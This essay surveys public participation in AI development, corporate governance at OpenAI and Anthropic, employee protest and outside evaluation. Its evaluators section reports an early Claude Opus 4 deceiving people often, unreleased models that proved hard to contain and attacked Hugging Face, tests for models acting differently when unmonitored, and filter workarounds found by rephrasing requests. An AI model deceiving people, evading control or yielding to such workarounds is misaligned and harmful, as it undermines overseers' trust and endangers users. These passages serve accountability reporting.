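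Ten of the practitioners also gave interviews, and none of them reported setting a system's objectives with its intended users or other people it would affect. Nearly all said the objectives came from their own management or a customer's. Three had asked outsiders whether an objective was worth pursuing. Eight of the ten said that what they learned from outsiders could conflict with the company's commercial interests. One had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group and found that management worried only about the company's reputation: "when it's bad press and it's gonna affect our numbers, we'll do a bit."

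The sample has several weaknesses. Ninety-nine of the 130 practitioners came through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Prolific had no filter for AI practitioners, so the researchers searched for people with related skills, such as coding, and then asked them screening questions. A quarter of the respondents had worked on AI for less than a year, 84 percent lived in Europe and 82 percent were men. The researchers advertised the survey as being about stakeholder involvement, which probably attracted people interested in it, so involvement may be even rarer among other practitioners. About two-thirds of the systems were for use inside an organisation. The results are therefore a better guide to ordinary business software than to the most capable models, which only a few companies build.

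The appendix also reports that 10 of 58 practitioners who built systems for regulated industries had brought in an outside party to assess risks, compared with 1 of 62 in other industries. Those in regulated industries were twice as likely to involve their own legal team. But only 2 of the 58 had involved the general public, compared with 3 of the 62. This suggests that companies respond to regulation by hiring people who can show that they comply, though regulated industries differ from others in many ways, so the comparison doesn't establish what the rules caused. Kallina and colleagues propose that the law require companies to report, at the start of development, how they agreed a system's objective with the communities it will affect. Such a specific rule might increase public involvement, which general regulation seems not to have done.

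### Why companies involve people so little

*Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed account of public participation from inside AI companies. The researchers, who worked at the Ada Lovelace Institute, interviewed nine practitioners at commercial AI labs and three outside experts between September 2022 and January 2023. The institute takes no money from technology companies. They found that the labs' public participation was piecemeal, gave participants no decision-making power and had little lasting effect on the companies. The researchers had picked many of the interviewees for their interest in the subject, yet most of them listed methods they had heard of and had few examples from their own work.

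Working with community groups was difficult because it takes time and money, and few AI practitioners know how to do it. Nobody was specifically responsible for it, and companies didn't reward employees who took it on. Some interviewees also held back because they feared exploiting the people they consulted. One said that previous efforts at a large company could amount to "we talked to some Black people. And they said it's fine." The same person recalled an instruction to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. A practitioner in the later survey also described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". Two anecdotes don't establish how common this is, but they show that a company can consult people without being open to what they say.

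General-purpose models make participation even harder. A company that builds software for ranking job applicants can ask some applicants about it. A model that can write code, give medical information and translate letters affects so many people in so many ways that it is hard to know whom to invite or what to ask. One interviewee told Groves and colleagues about a project that gathered members of the public to discuss the benefits and harms of AI models in general. The discussion lacked focus, and the company saw no useful result. Feedback on a specific product was much clearer.

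Academic projects face less commercial pressure, but they seem to share power only slightly more often. Delgado and colleagues reviewed 80 research papers about AI projects that used participatory methods. Participants helped to shape the user interface in all 80 projects, but they helped to shape the system's scope and purpose in only eight. They had a say over the model itself, such as its inputs, what it optimised for or its decision threshold, in only eight. For example, benefit claimants might help to word the letters that a fraud-detection system sends but have no say over how suspicious a claim must look to trigger one. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the 80 projects, and only three projects kept community members involved throughout.

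None of the 80 projects let participants decide against using AI at all. This finding is limited because the review covered only papers about designing an AI system, and a team that participants had persuaded to drop the idea would probably not have published one.

Delgado and colleagues also interviewed 12 researchers who had written the papers. Several had wanted more participation, but money ran out, university terms ended, or managers had already set the targets. One had asked participants to train models that would vote for them on how to allocate resources, since nobody could vote a hundred times a day. Such a model makes frequent participation practical, but someone has to check that it still votes as the person would.

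### Anthropic's public constitution

Since about 2022, some of the largest developers have tried asking samples of the public what general rules their AI systems should follow. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) reports that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all commissioned projects that drew on deliberative democracy by 2024. Asking about general rules makes it somewhat easier to consult the public on general-purpose models, because people can have a view on whether a chatbot should be impartial without knowing everything it might do.

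Anthropic's experiment used a training method called Constitutional AI. The developer writes a list of principles, known as a constitution. During training, a model compares possible answers and picks the one that fits a principle better, and the developer uses those choices to adjust the chatbot's behaviour. Anthropic's staff had put together the constitution for its Claude models from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In 2023, Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to see what would happen if members of the public supplied the principles. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe the process:

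1. Recruitment. A survey company found 1,002 American adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region. Its tools couldn't match them by race. The researchers screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI.
2. Proposals and votes. Participants used Polis, a website where people agree or disagree with short statements or pass on them. The researchers supplied 21 statements to begin with. After casting 30 votes, participants could add statements of their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
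3. Moderation. The researchers removed statements that were duplicates, nonsense, offensive or irrelevant, which left 275. They cut "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because a new constitution wouldn't give the model any means of reporting it.
4. Selection. Software sorted the participants into two groups according to how they voted. The researchers kept the statements that had the most support across both.
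5. Rewriting. They merged similar statements and turned each into an instruction. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".
6. Training. Anthropic trained one model on the public's constitution and another on its own, and kept everything else the same.

In the selection step, each statement's score was the share of the first group that would agree with it multiplied by the share of the second group that would:

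*score* = *P*(agree | group A) × *P*(agree | group B)

The lowest-scoring statement in the public's constitution scored 0.723. The researchers chose the cut-off so that this constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. A statement supported by 90 percent of one group and 80 percent of the other would score 0.72, just too low to be included. If group A were twice as large as group B, a proposal liked by 95 percent of A but only 40 percent of B would have the support of about 77 percent of all participants but score only 0.38.

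*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a comparison of AI alignment with legal reasoning, calls this a promising route to more democratic AI but objects that it involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring formula partly addresses this objection by preventing the larger group from outvoting the smaller one, but it doesn't protect minorities within a group. If a few dozen people with a rare disability vote much like everyone else on most statements, the software will group them with hundreds of others, and their disagreement on the one statement that matters to them will hardly affect its score.

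The public's constitution and Anthropic's overlapped by roughly half. The public's put more emphasis on objectivity and on making answers accessible, including to people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less bias than the model trained on Anthropic's constitution on all nine social dimensions the researchers tested, and was about as good at mathematics and general knowledge. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists are confident the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

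However, the model trained with public input gave answers to political survey questions that were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans than the other model's. This held for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model more often declined to give political opinions, in keeping with the participants' preference for impartiality. They also could not directly measure how closely either model followed its constitution.

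The participants had a lot of influence over the text of the public constitution, but the researchers decided which statements were out of scope, where to set the cut-off and how to word the final principles. Anthropic then decided what to do with the result. When it launched Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights. Even so, few other public consultations in AI have such a clear path from what participants asked for to the training of a product that people use.

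### OpenAI's grants and its Model Spec

OpenAI began by paying outside teams to design ways of consulting the public. Its call for applications, *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), described the effort as a complement to government regulation, not a substitute. Nearly 1,000 teams applied, and a committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts chose ten to receive $100,000 each. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) summarises what the ten teams learned.

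Among the encouraging results, one team developed guidelines for how chatbots should handle divisive subjects, including vaccines, and every guideline won the support of more than 72 percent of Democrats, Republicans and independents alike. Other results suggest that a survey can't easily settle a model's values. Many teams found that public opinion changed often, sometimes from day to day. Some found that the participants they recruited online were more optimistic about AI than other people. A team from Rappler, a Philippine news organisation, had trouble transcribing its discussions because speech-recognition tools worked poorly in Tagalog and other Filipino languages.

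The grants produced prototypes, code and lessons, but gave nobody a say over an OpenAI model. OpenAI said it would set up a "Collective Alignment" team to build a system for feeding public input into its models. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) reported that pilot studies with about 1,000 people had informed some changes to the Model Spec, the public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave.

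Another exercise followed that August. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. They didn't read the Model Spec. Each person read 5 to 20 prompts OpenAI had selected, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec. On average, people agreed with the model about 80 percent of the time. Disagreements were most common over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

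The 80 percent figure probably overstates somewhat how well the Model Spec captures people's preferences. OpenAI had earlier trained the ranking model on human preference data, which may partly explain why its rankings agreed with people's. OpenAI acknowledges this, and also that a different model might interpret the same rules differently.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher was better at catching subtle points, inferring from one conversation that people would want a chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But no researcher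 could read a million people's responses this closely.

The proposals then went to OpenAI's internal reviewers, who made the final decisions. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the company clarified its rules on political content but did not adopt proposals to allow erotica or political content tailored to particular audiences. When it published the results, OpenAI said it was less likely to accept changes to its higher-level rules, especially those that apply across its whole platform. The public could so influence a chatbot's default behaviour more easily than the limits OpenAI sets on everyone.

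There was a sensible reason to turn down the proposal on political content. A participant who ranks four answers to a single prompt sees one tailored message, which may be harmless, and has no reason to think about what a campaign could do with ten million of them. But OpenAI didn't raise this problem with the participants to see whether it changed their minds, or show them the final proposals to check that it had understood their views. It deserves some credit for publishing the participants' responses and listing changes it had refused, because this lets outsiders dispute its reasons.

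### Meta's community forums

Meta's forums give participants more of a chance to think about such trade-offs. The company ran a pilot on climate misinformation in 2022 and has since held forums with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab on chatbots, AI agents and bullying in virtual reality. The largest forum on AI, held in 2023, covered generative AI and had 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The 2024 forum had 887 participants from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey.

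A forum begins with a survey. Participants then read background material, discuss the subject online in groups of eight to ten moderated by an AI system, and question a panel of experts. Afterwards they answer the survey again. Meta's teams receive the results and a summary of the discussions, and Stanford publishes a report.

At some forums, a control group answers both surveys without taking part in the discussions. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) used one at the most recent forum, where 319 Americans deliberated about AI wearables, such as smart glasses. Suppose support for a feature rises from 50 to 62 percent among participants and from 50 to 53 percent in the control group. Deliberation would then account for about nine of the twelve points, and the other three would reflect news events or the effect of answering the same question twice. Such a comparison is good evidence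 of how discussion changes people's opinions, but not of whether those opinions changed anything at Meta.

Outsiders have to rely on Meta's own account of how its community forums affected its products. According to Meta, the forum on virtual reality "played a direct role" in its decision to offer mute assist, which uses automatic speech detection, to people who build public spaces in its virtual world. Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* says the forum on generative AI helped a team choose a more neutral style as the starting point for AI agents. The company also reports an "overwhelming consensus" that chatbots should use people's past conversations to improve the service, as long as users know about it.

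Because mute assist is a specific feature, it is reasonably good evidence that the forum influenced Meta, although Meta hasn't published the internal records that would show whether it was already planning the feature. The finding about past conversations is harder to interpret. Participants may well have believed what they said, but Meta's business depends on personal data, so it had a strong reason to want that answer. A forum is more convincing as a check on a company when it leads the company to do something inconvenient.

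Meta also chooses the subjects. It looks for questions that are important, difficult and broad enough to affect more than one product. Results on such questions stay useful for longer, but it is harder to trace a decision back to them. In November 2025, Meta held a forum on AI agents with Cohere, DoorDash, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal. The 503 participants, from India and the United States, were comfortable with agents that handled repetitive, low-risk tasks but wary of letting them make medical or financial decisions. They were more open to autonomous agents that needed a person's final approval. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, updated in March 2026, reports these findings but doesn't mention any change that the six companies made because of them.

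### Token participation

Critics worry that exercises like these make a company's decisions look more legitimate without giving anyone else power over them, a problem they sometimes call "participation washing". In an article for the OECD's AI policy website, *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, a researcher who has worked in Kenya, Malawi and the Philippines describes how this can happen even when the consultation is sincere. People help design a system, but after the project ends, the builders keep changing it and extending it to new uses without them. The builders then justify the system by saying they consulted the community, even though the community no longer has any authority over it.

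Another concern is who pays for the research. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) points out that big technology companies, which some people accuse of destabilising democracy, funded many of the projects that use language models to improve democratic decisions. Democracy Technologies' *Open AI's grant for deliberative processes* questioned the timing, since OpenAI and Meta took up public deliberation while governments were working out how to regulate them and the industry was sending mixed messages about regulation. OpenAI said its grants were no substitute for regulation, which partly answers this concern, but legislators could still get the impression that the public already has a say.

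The usual reply is that limited input still improves a product. One researcher whom Delgado and colleagues interviewed admitted often using "participatory" to mean two hours of someone's time, but thought this was "better than nothing". Tech Policy Press' *Let the public govern AI* argues that deliberation raises questions and insights that a company's teams may miss. Some evidence supports this. The model trained on the public's constitution was less biased than the one trained on Anthropic's, although the participants had no power to make Anthropic use it.

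Both sides can be right, because they are mostly discussing different things. A wheelchair user who points out a flaw in an app has improved it even if the company gave her no vote. But participants may be worse off for having taken part if a company uses the consultation to fend off a law that would have protected people better, or to launch a system they would have rejected. The reply that participation is "better than nothing" is also much stronger for decisions about how a system behaves than for decisions about whether to build it. None of the experiments by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta let participants stop or delay a release.

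Companies could make their consultations harder to dismiss without giving up the final decision. They could let participants choose some of the questions, show participants the proposed changes before adopting them, and promise beforehand to explain why they reject any suggestion. OpenAI has partly done the third, and Meta publishes updates on how it is using the results of its forums. Together, these measures would move a consultation up Arnstein's ladder by about one rung at most, but they would give outsiders much better evidence of whether it had any influence.

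The article on the OECD's website proposes going much further, by giving communities lasting authority over the systems they use. Its author is working with partners in Malawi on a system for reporting crises by voice, in which community councils are meant to oversee how the system uses data, when its model changes and where it operates. A similar project in the Philippines would let Indigenous communities control how others digitise and use their traditional knowledge. Both projects are at an early stage. The councils need money for travel, translation and members' time, they may be too slow in an emergency, and some groups within a community will have more influence than others.

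Such a council also needs an identifiable community. The users of a crisis line in one region of Malawi could plausibly choose representatives, but it is unclear who would choose them for everyone affected by a general-purpose chatbot. It is also unclear how a council in one country could bind a developer in another.

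## Who holds power over decisions inside AI companies

Executives share formal authority inside AI companies with directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. A foundation chooses all of OpenAI's directors, and a trust chooses most of Anthropic's. Both the foundation and the trust have public-interest missions. Ordinary employees have much less formal power, though they have sometimes forced their employers to change decisions.

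### The chain of authority

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, the directors choose and supervise the chief executive, and the chief executive is in charge of everyone else. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* points out that only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors, so directors have strong reasons to put shareholders' financial interests first. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. But this legal form gives the public no way to hold directors to account, so someone harmed by a chatbot can't vote out a director who neglected the public purpose.

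The two companies divide authority over releases as follows:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes all of them | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven; the co-founders' votes normally decide the other three |
| Who assesses a model's dangers | The Safety Advisory Group | Staff experts, with comments from colleagues and usually some outsiders |
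| Who decides on release | The chief executive or a designated alternative | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who can overrule them | The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release | The board, as the chief executive's superior; the board and the trust must also approve certain risk reports |

Who makes the final decisions is less certain at Anthropic than at OpenAI. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus doesn't make clear who has the final say over releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy fills much of this gap by naming the two officers who decide, but Anthropic can rewrite that policy.

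Researchers and product teams can delay a release but can't approve one. A launch needs finished test results and working filters, so an engineer who finds that a filter fails may delay it by a week or two. Executives decide whether the delay lasts longer.

Investors have less formal power than one might expect, given how much money they provide. The OpenAI Foundation owns only a minority stake in the company but chooses all of its directors. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic that carry almost no votes. Founders hold most of the votes at Meta and at Google's parent company, Alphabet, so other shareholders can't replace the board against the founders' wishes.

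### Google's advisory council

In March 2019, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight people. Its formal role was only to discuss and advise on difficult questions about AI, such as facial recognition and fairness. The members included a philosopher, a former American diplomat and the head of a drone company. They were supposed to meet four times that year and publish a summary of their discussions.

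More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against council member Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before it had met.

Google had picked all the council's members and could abolish it without anyone's consent. Employees had no formal say over the council, but they helped to end it before its members got to use their official role. A less divisive choice of members might have kept the council going, but the members would still have depended on Google to show them its plans and take their advice.

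### OpenAI's board and the return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's non-profit board had far more authority. In 2023 it controlled the company outright, had a duty to OpenAI's mission rather than to investors, and could dismiss the chief executive without asking them. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no board seat. Karnofsky, whose seat had come with the 2017 grant, was no longer a director.

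On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

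OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make employees stay. If the staff had gone to Microsoft, the board would have controlled a company with hardly anyone in it. Employees also had money at stake, because the crisis endangered a planned sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Many may simply have thought the board had acted badly, since it explained so little.

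Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review found the dismissal was prompted by a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, although people often describe it as a failed attempt to put safety before profit. The dismissal is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a board tried to stop a particular model. More relevant is a 2024 remark by Helen Toner, one of the four directors, that the board had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched, which would have left it no chance to delay the release.

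The foundation gained a more specific power in October 2025, when OpenAI signed a memorandum with California's attorney general after the campaign over its restructuring. The memorandum lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, is a nonvoting observer on the company's board. Many of the other foundation directors sit on both boards, which made Aprill, the tax scholar, doubt their detachment: "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

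OpenAI can't quietly drop this arrangement, because it made the promise to a state official, but it could ask to renegotiate. Jesse Fried of Harvard told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure got in the way of a stock-market listing, he wouldn't be surprised if the company went back to the attorneys general. There is no well-documented case of the committee halting a release. Executives may be fixing problems before the committee has to act, or the committee may be reluctant to confront executives, and outsiders can't tell which.

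### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic tried to solve the same problem with a group of trustees who have no financial interest in the company. The trust owns a special class of stock whose only important right is to elect directors. At first it could elect one of five directors, and that number was to rise to three as time passed or the company raised money, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The board now has seven seats, and the trust can fill four.

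The trustees also receive advance notice of some major decisions. One example, given by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, is transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trustees could then ask the directors they had elected to prevent the transfer. A Wall Street Journal account, published in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), says the trust can block important decisions. The agreement that governs the trust is not public, so it may contain such a power. But Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that the stock-market filing explicitly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy.

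#### Who the trustees are

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023, and trustees have elected their successors since. Of those five, only Neil "Buddy" Shah remains. He is the chair and also runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. One seat is empty, and the other current trustees are Richard Fontaine, the head of a national-security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, who joined in July 2026; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, who joined in October.

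The trust has lost much of its expertise in AI safety. Christiano, one of the field's best-known researchers, was among the first trustees and is now on the board of a rival's foundation. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the current trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Trustees can get technical advice, and someone who has run a central bank in a crisis may be better at resisting pressure than a machine-learning researcher. But the trustees will depend more on Anthropic's staff to tell them how dangerous a model is.

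The empty seat belonged to Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice. He left the trust in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Trustees can't own Anthropic shares, but they can evidently take a senior job at the company afterwards. Nothing suggests that this affected Cuéllar's conduct as a trustee, but a waiting period between the two roles would make the trust's independence more credible.

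#### Whether the trust controls the board

The trust has used its power to appoint directors, including Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis. One of its four directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and by early October the trustees hadn't replaced him, although the trust had a right to a majority of the board. loops points out that this left the trust's appointees with three of the six occupied seats, while Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and an investors' representative held the rest. In a tie, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, normally had the deciding vote.

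Critics have also asked whether shareholders could get rid of the trust. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that large enough supermajorities of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. It defended this as a safeguard for an experimental design. The blog post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

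Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 changed which shareholders have influence. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven co-founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. People who buy ordinary shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote, according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Other employees get a separate class of stock that votes on only a few matters. In Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

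The founders' share disappears once the group that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, so the trust could become much more powerful in the long run. Until then, the founders may protect Anthropic's mission from impatient investors, but the trust was also supposed to be a check on the founders.

The trust's control of the board has had a side effect that benefits management. Because the trust elects most directors, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and doesn't need an independent committee for nominations and corporate governance. Reuters reported, in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, that Anthropic used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. The board has a separate committee on safety and risk, whose members in late October were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

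There is no public record of the trust stopping a training run or a release. Anthropic never expected it to intervene in ordinary decisions, so the lack of a record doesn't necessarily mean the trust is weak. According to Anthropic, Zachary Robinson, one of the original trustees, wrote when he left that he was impressed by how far the company's commitment to safety had endured. A farewell message on the company's own website is weak evidence, and publishing the trust agreement would help outsiders more. Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character" of the five trustees.

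### Employee protest since Project Maven

The best-known employee protest in AI began at Google in 2018, over the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to leave the programme, and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google said it wouldn't renew its contract. It then published AI principles that ruled out building AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms.

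The employee protest over Google's work on the Pentagon's Project Maven is about the clearest case of people influencing an AI developer without formal authority over the decision. Leaked emails suggested that Google had expected the work to grow from $15 million a year to as much as $250 million, so it probably would have continued without the protest. But the employees changed only what Google did, and the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors.

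Google kept working with the military in other areas, and in February 2025 it removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles. That December, the Pentagon launched an AI platform for its staff with Google's Gemini as the first model. Google had also become less tolerant of protest. In April 2024 it fired about 50 people after sit-ins over a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government. Large layoffs across the industry had probably made such firings less risky for executives than in 2018, when companies were competing hard for engineers.

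Employees usually owe their employer confidentiality, which makes it hard for them to warn outsiders about a danger. Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and a company can take large risks with an AI model without breaking any law. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this argument in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed.

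A month earlier, journalists had revealed that employees leaving OpenAI could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former staff from those terms. Since January 2026, Californian law has protected employees of the largest AI developers when they report certain catastrophic risks, and has required those companies to have an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The protection mainly covers people whose job is to assess or manage these risks, so an engineer on an unrelated product who notices something alarming may not qualify.

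### Doubts about unreleased models

Dissent inside the companies has since grown. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report published in November, draws on more than two dozen sources who described the internal debates at both companies. Many employees no longer believe that the companies can safely release their strongest internal models, which have been difficult to contain or control in tests. Some think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models altogether. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and staff with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would put profit first.

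OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so harmed its own interests, and that it had already delayed the start of training for a recent model in order to improve security. Neither company attributed these steps to its employees, and the employees are anonymous, so there is no way to tell how many share these fears or whether they have raised them with the board.

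One option under discussion is to keep future frontier models inside the companies. This would make some of the safeguards described above less useful, since the power to halt a release doesn't stop a company from using a model itself. Unreleased models were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the company's scaling policy covers development as well as deployment. But outsiders usually learn about a model when the company launches it, so without a launch, employees may be the only people able to warn anyone.

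### What outside evaluators can change

Independent testers could supply some of this missing information. They might spend a few weeks trying to get a model to help with a cyberattack, or checking whether it behaves differently when there is no sign that it is being monitored. Companies generally decide which version the testers see and for how long. In 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for some safety tests from months to days.

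Government institutes depend on companies' cooperation too. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, the Financial Times reported that Britain's AI Security Institute received no access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. The British government responded that the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic.

Evaluators have different sources of funding. Taxpayers fund the government institutes. METR relies mainly on donations and has said that it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Other evaluators sell their services to developers, so they have the same conflict of interest as the auditors companies will hire under the September 2026 accord. Evaluators that rely on developers only for access have a milder conflict.

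Evaluators normally can't block a release. They can persuade the company to fix something, and there are documented cases of this:

- In 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and found that it deceived people so often that Apollo advised against deploying it, even internally. Anthropic released a later version, in which it said it had largely fixed the underlying problem.
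- The same year, the American government's AI testing centre found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that an attacker could combine to take control of a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.
- Britain's AI Security Institute found a way around the filters on Anthropic's models that worked for many different harmful requests. Anthropic said it had restructured its safeguards in response.

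In the last two cases, the company credited the outsiders with finding the specific flaw it fixed, which is strong evidence of influence. The evidence in the Apollo case is a little weaker, because Anthropic's staff had already noticed related problems. All three companies' responses were small steps compared with cancelling a product. Cases in which an evaluator persuaded a developer to abandon a finished model are much harder to find. In October 2026, METR published a review of how OpenAI monitors the AI agents it uses internally, which shows that evaluators can now examine a company's practices as well as its models.

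The American government made the most forceful response to an outside test. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) described media reports that Amazon's researchers had tested Anthropic's Fable model after its release and got information about software vulnerabilities from it by rephrasing their questions. They took this finding to the White House, which then restricted the model's export. According to some reports, they had told Anthropic first. Amazon may have been genuinely alarmed, but it also sells rival models.

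Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry almost no votes. If the reports are right, Amazon affected the company far more by passing a test result to officials than it could have as a shareholder. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) pointed out that the government had shown it could stop a model from spreading, without settling who should make that decision or on what evidence. Toner, the former OpenAI director, suggested regularly assessing the most capable models inside each company, perhaps every quarter, which would also cover models that a company never releases.

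### Engineers compared with advocates

Some people who want to influence AI development conclude that they should persuade engineers rather than lobby or attend forums, and there is a good case for this. A few thousand Google employees ended a military contract in about two months, and OpenAI's staff reversed a board decision in a few days. No advocacy group has done anything comparable at a summit. Engineers also write the tests and filters, and they know about problems long before outsiders do.

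In both cases, however, the employees acted together, and a large part of the workforce agreed. The OpenAI staff were also supporting their former chief executive, whom Microsoft backed. Researchers who oppose their executives tend to have less success. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the control of superhuman AI. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned the following May, saying that his team had struggled to get the computing power it needed and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike had more expertise and access than almost any advocate, but he couldn't decide how the company used its computing power.

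Executives also face financial and competitive pressure. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing includes $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. The company will need enormous revenue to pay for them, and it earns nothing from customers on a model it holds back. Investors without votes can still refuse to buy more shares. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to get AI to speed up AI development, and that it won't slow down unilaterally.

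Anthropic's stated reason is that if it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". *Who elected Anthropic* quotes this passage from the company's scaling policy and objects that a commitment which depends on competitors is hardly a constraint. The objection is too strong, because Anthropic did delay training for security, and OpenAI accepted the cost of its September pause. But both pauses were temporary and voluntary. Engineers can make one company's models safer by persuading its executives to add a safeguard, but they can't slow the whole industry unless rivals agree or a government requires it.

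## How advocates use legislation, lawsuits and public pressure

A law can bind a developer and its rivals at the same time, so no company has to slow down alone. Advocates can campaign for such a law, sue a company over harm to a user, or press an official to use existing powers. They can do all of this without the developer's agreement, but they need a governor, a judge or an attorney general to side with them, and companies can make their case to the same people.

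### SB 1047 and the 2024 veto

Many leading American AI developers are based in California, so the state can regulate them without waiting for Congress. In 2024, Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most powerful AI models. Three groups led the campaign for it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth-led group Encode Justice (now Encode), and Economic Security California Action.

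According to a later analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the bill would have required developers to put in place safety protocols and a way to shut a model down before they started training it. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to hire an outside auditor.

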